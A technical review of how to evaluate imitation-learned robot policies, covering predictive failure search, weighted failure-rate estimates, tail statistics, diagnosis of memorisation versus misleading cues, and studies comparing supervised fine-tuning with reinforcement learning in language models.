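Recent search methods for imitation-trained robots mostly address the difficulty of finding failures when each real trial is slow and the number of possible scenes is huge. The policies they test fail often enough that rarity is not the main problem.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a four-step method for predicting, without running the robot, how a change in the scene will affect a policy.

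1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and have an image generator edit them, for example by adding a person beside the table. A second model discards edits that don't match the request.
2. Pass each edited image through the policy and measure how far its internal features lie from those of the nearest training images.
3. Flag images beyond a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
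4. Use the share of edited images that are not flagged as the predicted success rate.

They tested this on two diffusion policies for grasping, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. More than 500 real trials covered twelve changes, including coloured lights, new backgrounds, distracting objects and a different table height. The predictions missed the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone would produce an average gap of up to about 9 points, so the 10-point error is about as low as this test could show, and the 19-point error is clearly worse.

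The ranking of the changes was more useful than the exact figures. RoboART correctly predicted that one policy would still work with a person near the table but not with a new table height, which lowered its success rate from about 65% to about 10%. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions, and success rates in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

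RoboART measures how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy and uses this as a proxy for failure. It uses only the first image of an episode, and it can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. It also doesn't find individual rare failures, because someone first has to think of the change to test.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) try to reduce that dependence on the tester's imagination. They record successes and failures under a limited set of changes and train a network to map episodes with similar outcomes to nearby points in a space. A reinforcement-learning agent then searches that space for failures without running the robot, taking the outcome at each point from the nearest recorded episode.

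Given one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier in 81% of cases, averaged over three simulated tasks. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54% when given five examples. On changes that RoboMD had not seen, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four tasks. This is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests. RoboMD is also unlikely to find a kind of failure unlike any in the recordings, because it takes every outcome from the nearest recorded episode.

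Further training on the failures it selected raised one lifting policy's accuracy from 68% to 93%. Training on all the known failures used about seven times as much data and raised accuracy to 85%.

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures by running the policy in simulation and learning from each result. The task is to pick up one of seven objects, and a scene consists of the object, its position and its orientation. After each episode, the search retrains a simple classifier on all results so far. It then generates new candidate scenes, sorts them by how different they are from those already tested, and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will fail. Each search ran for 200 episodes and was repeated ten times. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed, using the best search variant for each model.

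| Model | Random scenes | Scenes spread widely, no classifier | Best search with a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Spreading the scenes out had almost no effect by itself, so the gain came from the classifier. The failures also covered slightly more of the table than those from random testing, which means the search was not just repeating one bad scene.

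The gain is less than a factor of two, far smaller than in the humanoid experiment, but it could not have been much larger because the model already fails in 35.6% of random scenes. At that rate, even a perfect search would find failures only 2.8 times as fast as random sampling. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in its success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. That wording is misleading, because the model did not change. The second figure depends on how good the search was. The search also did not record the probability of drawing each scene, so weighting can't convert the second figure into a failure rate.

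### Weighted failure rates from 50 real trials

He, Tian and colleagues did record those probabilities in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026). They trained a small network to predict from the initial scene whether a policy would fail, and used its scores to choose test scenes for a real robot arm whose task was to put a banana on a plate. They tested each policy in 50 trials.

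| Policy | Weighted failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2% to 16.7% |
| Further trained on randomly chosen data | 18.1% | 9.4% to 28.3% |
| Original plus a specialist for risky scenes | 3.7% | 1.3% to 6.6% |

The interval for the original policy is about as narrow as 140 ordinary trials would give, so the weighting seems to have saved many trials. But the weights were very uneven. The effective sample size, (Σ W)² / Σ W², equals the number of trials when all weights are the same, and here it was 12.4. A small number of scenes that the network predicted to be safe therefore carried much of the total weight, and a failure in one of them could have changed the estimate considerably.

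The intervals don't reflect this risk. He, Tian and colleagues computed them by *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing the 50 recorded trials at random many times and recalculating the rate each time. Redrawing can't produce a failure that never happened, so 50 trials without a failure would give an interval from 0% to 0%, although the true failure rate could be 6%.

The same network also chose the training data and decided from the initial scene of each trial whether the specialist or the original policy would control the arm. If it wrongly rates a scene as safe, the system leaves that scene to the original policy and the evaluator seldom tests it. A separate predictor for the evaluation, or a batch of random trials, would make such a mistake easier to notice.

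### What to report

The report should present a failure found by a search as an individual case, with its exact starting state so that others can reproduce it. The report's statistics should come from episodes with known probabilities.

1. Before testing, divide the contexts into groups and set the distance thresholds that separate states near the demonstrations from those farther away.
2. Report the successes, failures and number of episodes for each group, with a 95% interval and the group's share of expected use.
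3. Name the worst group and test it again with new episodes.
4. Report low quantiles of the reward and the mean of the worst outcomes, as well as the average.
5. When comparing two policies, run them from the same starts and count the starts on which each one failed and the other didn't.

The distance groups give the same curve as the one behind the generalisation boundary.

The retest in step 3 is necessary because the worst of many groups usually looks worse than it is. If ten groups of 20 episodes each all have a true success rate of 90%, there is a 76% chance that at least one will score 80% or lower. New episodes from the worst-scoring group give an estimate free of this bias.

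Step 5 can reveal harm that an improved average hides. He, Tian and colleagues compared two versions of a reinforcement-learning controller for a simulated robot dog on 119,920 matched episodes. The new version succeeded in 681 episodes where the old one had failed, but failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but the total number of successes alone would not have given anyone a reason to look for the new failures.

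### Low quantiles and the mean of the worst outcomes

The 5% quantile of the reward is the value that the policy falls to or below in 5% of episodes. It doesn't show how bad those episodes are. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the mean of the worst outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, define it for the worst share α as

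CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ from 0 to α of F⁻¹(u) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the total reward. For 1,000 equally weighted episodes and α = 0.05, this is the average of the 50 lowest totals.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that standard imitation methods aim to match the expert's average reward and ignore the rest of the reward distribution. Suppose an expert driver always scores 0.9, while the imitator scores 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their averages are equal, but the mean over the worst 10% of episodes is 0.9 for the expert and 0 for the imitator.

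One proposed method trains the policy to match the expert's whole distribution of rewards. It measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. If this distance is at most ε, the average rewards differ by at most ε, but the averages over the worst fraction α of episodes can differ by up to ε/α. For the worst 5% of episodes, a distance of 0.01 therefore allows a difference of up to 0.2 in average reward.

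These statistics can only distinguish between failures that the reward scores differently. When every episode scores 0 or 1, they give no information beyond the failure rate. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a mean of 0 over its worst 5% of episodes and 0.5 over its worst 10%, however serious its failures are. The evaluator should grade the failures, for instance by recording whether the robot missed the object, dropped it or hit someone.

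They also need many episodes, since the mean of the worst 5% of 100 episodes is an average of only five. An evaluator can still bound a quantile by counting episodes. The 3/n rule applies to rewards as well as failures, so with 95% confidence, at most about 3% of future episodes will score below the lowest of 100. At the same confidence level, the second-lowest of 100 scores is a lower bound on the 5% quantile. No such bound exists for the mean of the worst outcomes unless the evaluator knows the lowest possible reward, because an unseen episode could score arbitrarily low.

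The *interquartile mean*, a popular statistic in reinforcement learning, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It works well for comparing training methods when a few unusual training runs would distort the average. But when applied to test episodes, it discards rare failures. A policy that scores 0 in 24% of episodes and 1 in the others has an interquartile mean of 1.

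### Does a small standard deviation show generalisation?

Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, argue that a smaller standard deviation of the episodic reward indicates better generalisation to unseen scenarios. They introduce UfO, a method that learns from an expert's states without seeing the actions, and compare it with five other methods on 10,000 starts that did not occur in training. These are the average rewards and standard deviations in three of their five environments.

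| Method | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,530 ± 12.3 | 5,765 ± 621 | 9,512 ± 539 |
| UfO | 3,573 ± 8.6 | 5,904 ± 398 | 9,960 ± 589 |
| MAHALO | 1,034 ± 0.6 | 904 ± 37 | 155 ± 4 |

MAHALO has both the lowest reward and the smallest standard deviation of the six methods in all three environments, so it fails in nearly the same way every time. The proposed criterion would therefore rank it as the best at generalising.

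Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as the paper also does, doesn't solve the problem. In Hopper, the ratio is 0.06% for MAHALO and 0.24% for UfO, and MAHALO's is also lower in the other two environments. Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues note that methods that fail to learn often vary little, and recommend reading the ratio together with the average reward.

When the average is high, a small standard deviation limits how many episodes can have failed. For any distribution, at most 1/(1 + k²) of episodes can score k or more standard deviations below the mean. In Hopper, a score of half UfO's average is 208 standard deviations below the mean, so none of the 10,000 episodes can have scored that low. In HalfCheetah, half the average is only 8.5 standard deviations below the mean, so up to 138 episodes could have.

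UfO was consistent in Hopper, but that is evidence of generalisation only if the starting states differ in ways that matter, and Hopper's barely differ. The lookup baseline in Hopper and the replay baseline in MountainCar also had small standard deviations. A small standard deviation can therefore come from a policy that generalises, one that repeats a recording where the recording works, or one that always falls over.

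### Bounds on an average and bounds on a distribution

Statistical guarantees for imitation policies differ in what they bound. A confidence interval for a success rate bounds an average, since each episode counts as one if it succeeds and zero if it fails. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) also work with averages in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, which compares the success rates of two policies. Unlike an ordinary significance test, their procedure lets the evaluator check results as they come in and stop early once the difference is clear, without raising the risk of a false conclusion.

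Yeganegi and colleagues also base their training method on a bound on an average. With high probability, the policy's average error in predicting noise on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the trained and initial distributions of the network's weights. In at least one of their main experiments, they multiplied this distance by 0.0001, so the quantity they minimised was no longer a valid bound.

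*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a limited number of test episodes to bound the whole distribution of performance. It gives a worst-case curve for the probability of scoring at or below each value, from which readers can take any quantile.

Bounding everything at once has a cost in the tail. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, allows the true curve to lie above the observed one by at most

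√(ln 20 / 2n)

at every point, with 95% confidence. For 100 episodes this is 12 percentage points. If none of the 100 failed, the inequality allows a failure rate of up to 12%, while the 3/n rule, which deals with that one number, gives 3%. An evaluator who cares mainly about disasters should choose a bound designed for the tail before running the test.

### One comparison, reported badly and well

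Suppose a robot arm has to put a soup can in a basket. An episode scores 1 for success, 0 for a miss, and −10 if the arm knocks something off the table. In the kitchen where the arm will work, the can is within 2 cm of a demonstrated position 90% of the time, 2 to 5 cm away 8% of the time, and 5 to 10 cm away 2% of the time. These numbers are all invented.

An evaluator draws 100 ordinary episodes for each of two policies, P and Q, and publishes this table.

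| Policy | Success rate | AER ± standard deviation | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97% | 0.97 ± 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Q | 92% | 0.92 ± 0.27 | 1.00 |

P seems more successful and more consistent, but the table gives no intervals, and the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Only about two episodes per policy had the can more than 5 cm from a demonstrated position.

A second evaluator runs both policies from the same 300 starts, 100 in each distance group. The cells below show the number of episodes out of 100, with 95% intervals in brackets. (These intervals are two-sided, so zero out of 100 has an upper limit of nearly 4 rather than 3.)

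| Distance from a demonstrated position | Share of use | P succeeds | Q succeeds | P knocks something off | Q knocks something off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 90% | 100 (96–100) | 92 (85–96) | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) |
| 2 to 5 cm | 8% | 80 (71–87) | 95 (89–98) | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) |
| 5 to 10 cm | 2% | 20 (13–29) | 85 (76–91) | 20 (13–29) | 1 (0–5) |

Weighting each group by its share of use gives estimates for this kitchen.

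| Estimate for this kitchen | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Average reward | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 5% quantile of the reward | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of episodes | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Accidents per 1,000 episodes | 4 | 0.2 |

P still succeeds more often, and even its 5% quantile is better, because P fails in fewer than 5% of episodes. But its failures are much worse. The first evaluator had a 67% chance of seeing no accidents from P in 100 episodes.

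The accident estimates need a caveat. Every observed accident happened in the farthest group, so the estimates count the accident rate in the other two groups as zero. By the 3/n rule, either policy could still have up to 27 accidents per 1,000 episodes of use from the nearest group alone. Lowering that limit to below 1 would take about 2,700 accident-free episodes in the nearest group. The evaluator has shown that P is more dangerous when the can is far from its demonstrated positions, but not that Q is safe.

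The owner of a different kitchen can also use the group results to recalculate the average reward for that kitchen. If the can is 5 to 10 cm away in 5% of episodes and within 2 cm in 87%, P's average reward falls from 0.93 to 0.84, while Q's falls from 0.92 to 0.91.

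## Telling memorisation apart from other causes of failure

In the kitchen comparison, policy P knocked something off the table in 20 of the 100 episodes where the soup can stood farthest from its demonstrated positions. P may have been repeating stored movements, but it may instead have relied on a misleading cue or drifted off course through small errors, or its cameras may not have shown what it needed. These causes need different fixes, so an evaluator should find the cause before anyone retrains the policy.

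### Four causes and their signs

| Cause | What a recorded episode shows | Change that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of an unsuitable action | A fluent movement that nearly matches one demonstration and ends where that demonstration ended | Move the object close to a different demonstrated position, and the arm switches to that recording |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | Behaviour that varies with something irrelevant, such as the camera's position | Change only the cue, then break its correlation with the task in the training data and retrain |
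| Drift after small errors | Good actions at first, then a growing distance from the demonstrated states | Put the agent back in a demonstrated state partway through, or add expert corrections in the states it reached |
| Missing information | The same action in situations that need different ones but look identical to the policy | Supply the missing variable and retrain |

Putting the agent back in a demonstrated state is the easiest of these changes to make, but success from there doesn't show why the agent failed before. A policy that recalls its demonstrations will succeed, but so will one that had only drifted. A policy that relies on a cue may also succeed if the cue is back in its usual place. The timing of the error is more informative. If the first action is wrong, drift can't be the cause, because no errors have built up yet.

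Expert corrections, as in DAgger, are more useful for fixing a failure than for identifying its cause. They add the right actions in the states where the policy went wrong, which can help whether the cause is memorisation, misleading cues or drift.

To check whether the policy's observations lack information it needs, a person can try to choose the robot's actions from those observations alone. If the policy acts on single images, the person should see single images in random order, because someone watching a video can also use what they remember from earlier frames.

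Recall and reliance on a misleading cue can also occur together, because a policy can use an irrelevant cue to choose which stored movement to output.

Gavenski and colleagues call current imitation agents "sophisticated memorisation machines" and trace both memorisation and compounding errors to mimicry. But an agent can make small errors without replaying a stored action. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026), Nishi, Tang and colleagues trained a diffusion model to plan paths through a simulated maze. The planner learned to solve the maze, but slight detours tended to make its paths longer than the demonstrated ones. An evaluator can check for such detours by comparing path lengths in successful episodes with those in the demonstrations.

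### The brake light and the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that supplying a missing variable can also make a policy worse. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light and gets a low training error. On the road, the car fails to brake because the network relies on a light that comes on only when the car brakes. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

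An agent's previous action can mislead it in the same way as the brake light. On the five-by-five floor, the expert moves right four times and then up four times. A policy that repeats its previous action agrees with the expert on six of the seven steps after the first. It gets only the turn wrong, so it keeps moving right into the outer wall until time runs out.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games. One set of policies received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a symbol on the screen. For the other set, the extra number was random noise or the screen had no symbol. Both sets used the same demonstrations and network designs, and both had almost no error on held-out expert data.

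The policies that didn't receive the previous action as input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to get close, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path and the other did not. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

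| Policy | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to be convincing by themselves, but the policy with history did worse on all three driving measures despite its better predictions.

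Recordings alone may not reveal which variable is misleading. In MountainCar, the two variables that determine the expert's action have 0.38 and 0.71 bits of mutual information with it, and the previous action falls between them at 0.65 bits. A statistical test that accounted for the preceding state and action didn't help either, because it made all three look almost irrelevant.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used experiments to find the right variables. They trained a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs and giving it a record of which ones were hidden. With n inputs, the network represents 2^n policies, one for each subset. They ran some of these policies, recorded the rewards, and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each input helped or hurt. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. DAgger eventually reached similar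 rewards, but it needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

An evaluator can test a finished policy more simply by setting the suspected variable by hand. If switching on the brake light makes the car brake on an empty road, the policy depends on the light.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find which inputs to hide, without querying the expert. They characterise causal confusion as low error on recorded data combined with poor control. That combination is a useful warning, but ordinary drift also produces it.

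Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem from drift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work that attributes causal confusion to feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs. It also lists several known forms, including driving policies that receive the car's speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form.

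For diagnosis, the experiment matters more than the name given to the failure. In the comparison by de Haan and colleagues, the policies differed only in whether they had access to the previous action, so that access must have caused the gap, even if drift then made the damage worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) shows why the problem is hard to avoid. In the tasks it covers, a single observation leaves out part of the state, so the policy needs a history, but the history also reveals the previous action. An evaluator who adds history to fix a counting failure should therefore check whether the robot has started to repeat its previous action.

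### Shortcuts in collections of robot data

Misleading cues can also come from how people collect data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in the part they analysed, only 165 appear in more than one laboratory's data.

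A policy trained on such data can identify the laboratory from the background and choose a task on that basis. In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues asked three policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in another laboratory's part of the data.

They measure the risk by how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a relevant factor u, such as the object to fetch. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or objects in common, the normalised mutual information is

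I(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and the score is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the object. With four equally common viewpoints and four objects in each dataset, C is 8 and the score falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a scene resembles, but this only narrows eight objects down to four. Datasets that share viewpoints or objects weaken the link further.

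A test on a real robot arm shows how to confirm that a policy relies on such a cue. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras, so the policy had to fetch the snack bag using the left camera and the tissue bag using the right.

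| Training data | Success with swapped cameras | Shortcut score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 0.6 |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 75% | 0 |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |

There were ten trials per condition, so the improvement from 20% to 75% is probably an increase from 4 to 15 successes out of 20, which is too large to be chance. The third object also added new demonstrations, which might have helped regardless of viewpoint. The artificial images are the better control because they reused the original movements and changed only the apparent camera view.

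More variety doesn't always help. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero on unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint, because every viewpoint now identified a task.

They also found that policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. The success rate is zero while a policy does the wrong task and stays at zero until it learns the right one, so an evaluator who doesn't record which object the arm approached would miss the improvement.

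### Experts who cannot see the answer

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) found that the way an expert demonstrates a task can greatly affect an imitation agent's success on new tasks. They hid part of the task from the person giving the demonstrations but trained the policy on the full images. If imitation agents could only memorise, the way the expert demonstrates should make little difference to that success.

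In one experiment, people steered a robot arm to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes, with two cameras on the arm's wrist. For the "blindfolded" demonstrations, software masked the shape of the hole on the person's screen, so they had to feel around until the peg went in. In two further conditions, the person saw the whole image through random noise. The next table shows success rates for policies trained on 400 demonstrations with the square and the star.

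| What the expert saw | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding too much from the experts made their demonstrations worse. Under severe noise, the experts succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 100% when they saw everything or when only the hole was masked.

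Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, so policies trained on them had more data. For one peg shape, the average length rose from 69 steps to 194. Zisselman and colleagues controlled for this in a maze game, where the blindfold hid everything except the player's immediate surroundings. They trained a policy on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps in 2,000 blindfolded ones. That policy still did much better on its training mazes than on new ones. They did not run this control for the pegs.

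Their theory bounds how far a cloned policy falls short of the best policy, averaged over tasks. One term in the bound is proportional to

√(I / m)

where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is the amount of information about the particular task that the expert uses. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves this term, and so does cutting I to a quarter. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, which doesn't hold for the robot arm, so the peg results support the idea rather than test the formula.

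If an expert observes more than the policy, some of the expert's choices will look arbitrary given the policy's information. A blindfolded expert observes less than the policy, so the policy has everything it needs to reproduce the expert's choices, provided it can remember earlier observations. Zisselman and colleagues used networks with memory for this reason.

These results contradict the claim that imitation agents fail whenever the context changes, but they don't rule out memorisation. Feeling around for a hole works for many peg shapes, so a policy could succeed on a new peg by repeating a search memorised from the demonstrations. A lookup baseline on the same demonstrations would show how much of the success comes from recall, but Zisselman and colleagues don't report one.

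"Unseen" also had a fairly narrow meaning here, either new shapes on the same robot or new mazes from the same generator. Test results for large robot policies vary greatly with how "unseen" is defined. For example, MolmoAct2 coped with the new colours and counts in VLA-REPLICA, but every model in *The Imitator Game* did badly on entirely new tasks without further training.

Adding training environments can help a lot, as it did for the maze networks of Nolte and colleagues. But the viewpoint experiments show that the environments must vary independently of the task. Xing and colleagues suggest that π0.5 performs well because its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and kept some factors fixed while varying others, but they did not test this explanation.

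### Language models trained on recorded solutions

Researchers have the same dispute about memorisation in language models, where experiments are cheaper. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded solutions one word fragment at a time. This is behavioural cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones.

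Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to use four cards to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the actions were compass directions such as "north" in training, but directions such as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rules in both tasks.

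Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives results in per cent, with new rules in the first four rows and new images in the last two.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new action words (per step) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
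| Navigation with images, new action words (per step) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, but by widely varying amounts. RL improved the card game under new rules by only 3 to 3.5 points. The scores in the last row are consistent with a test of 18 routes. If so, RL raised the number of successes from 3 to 14, while SFT lowered it by only one.

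RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any, the model's answers were too disorganised for RL to improve them, and after too much, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

The collapse to 1.3% is suspicious, because a model that could no longer navigate should still sometimes pick the right direction by chance. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found an explanation using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then asked for other symbols. They also built a "fake" test in which they asked for the new symbols but accepted only the old words.

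The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. "Varied names" means every training example used random words for the four moves and explained them in the prompt. "Reasoning" means the recorded solutions included intermediate steps.

| Training | Original names | Numbers as names | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
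| SFT, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first model scored 0.93 on the fake test, so it could still solve the puzzles and was answering in the old vocabulary. The instructions had never varied in training, so a model could ignore them without increasing its training error.

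Varied names solved this problem but did not help with harder puzzles, where the recorded reasoning helped instead. The explanation also does not cover every case. In the card game, the fake test gave 0.68 for a Llama model but only 0.01 for Qwen.

The comparison with RL is less clear than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its average score on these same tests. The recorded reasoning came from a model trained with RL on each task, so the strongest SFT results partly depend on RL.

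Poor generalisation can also come from too little training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 worked solutions to maths problems. After one pass through the data, it had improved at maths but gained little or got worse at several other tasks. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Scores on several of these tests fell before they recovered, so a researcher who stopped training early could have blamed memorisation.

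Repetition alone did not hurt performance. With the same number of training steps and batch size, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 solutions once. But poor solutions lowered the score to 38.4%, weaker models copied the length of the reasoning without its benefits, and training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

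In the newest of these studies, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave RL and SFT similar amounts of data. RL normally learns from several attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses only one correct solution for each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL when it had one solution per problem, but did about as well when it had around 138,000 attempts, matching RL's total. Around 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers. Training on a mixture of 90% data from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model worked better than RL.

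This is good evidence that copying recorded solutions doesn't by itself prevent generalisation. But it doesn't show that SFT can replace RL, because most of the data in the best mixture came from a model that RL had already improved.

Some of the apparent failures may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. After SFT on the larger model's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably gave its answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

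The question is still open for models that handle images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage there and tries to reduce it by filtering the training data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT. The experiments with varied names and matched data support that view for text.

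### Diagnosing one failed episode

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a soup can in a basket from 60 demonstrations, with the can in 12 different positions. A sauce bottle always stood 15 cm to the right of the can. In a test episode, the evaluator moves only the can, and the gripper closes on air 6 cm away from it, almost exactly at a demonstrated can position. This looks like recall. (The example and its results are invented.)

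1. **Repeat the episode.** The evaluator restores the starting state and runs it ten times. The gripper closes on the same empty spot every time, so the failure is not a random slip.

2. **Check the information.** A person steers the arm using single images from the policy's cameras and picks up the can in all ten attempts. The images therefore contain enough information to do the task.

3. **Check for drift.** The evaluator steers the gripper to 3 cm above the can, clears any actions still waiting to be executed, and hands control to the policy. The arm moves away from the can and returns to the empty spot. Accumulated errors can't explain this, because the policy started from a good position.

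4. **Restore the demonstrated arrangement.** With the can back in its old place, the arm succeeds ten times out of ten. This is what one would expect from recall, but also from a policy that locates the can by looking 15 cm to the left of the bottle.

5. **Move only the bottle.** The evaluator puts the can back in its test position and shifts the bottle so that the spot 15 cm to its left is 3 cm from any demonstrated can position. A policy that repeats recordings should reach for one of the 12 demonstrated positions. Instead, the gripper closes 15 cm to the left of the bottle, where no demonstration ever went. The policy has worked out a new movement from the wrong object, so the cause is a misleading cue.

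6. **Break the correlation and retrain.** The evaluator records 20 new demonstrations with the can and the bottle placed independently, and another 20 with the usual 15 cm between them. One copy of the policy trains on each set in addition to the original data. From 20 new starts, the first copy succeeds 17 times and the second 3 times. If both had improved equally, the extra data would have been enough to explain the gain, and the diagnosis would have remained unconfirmed.
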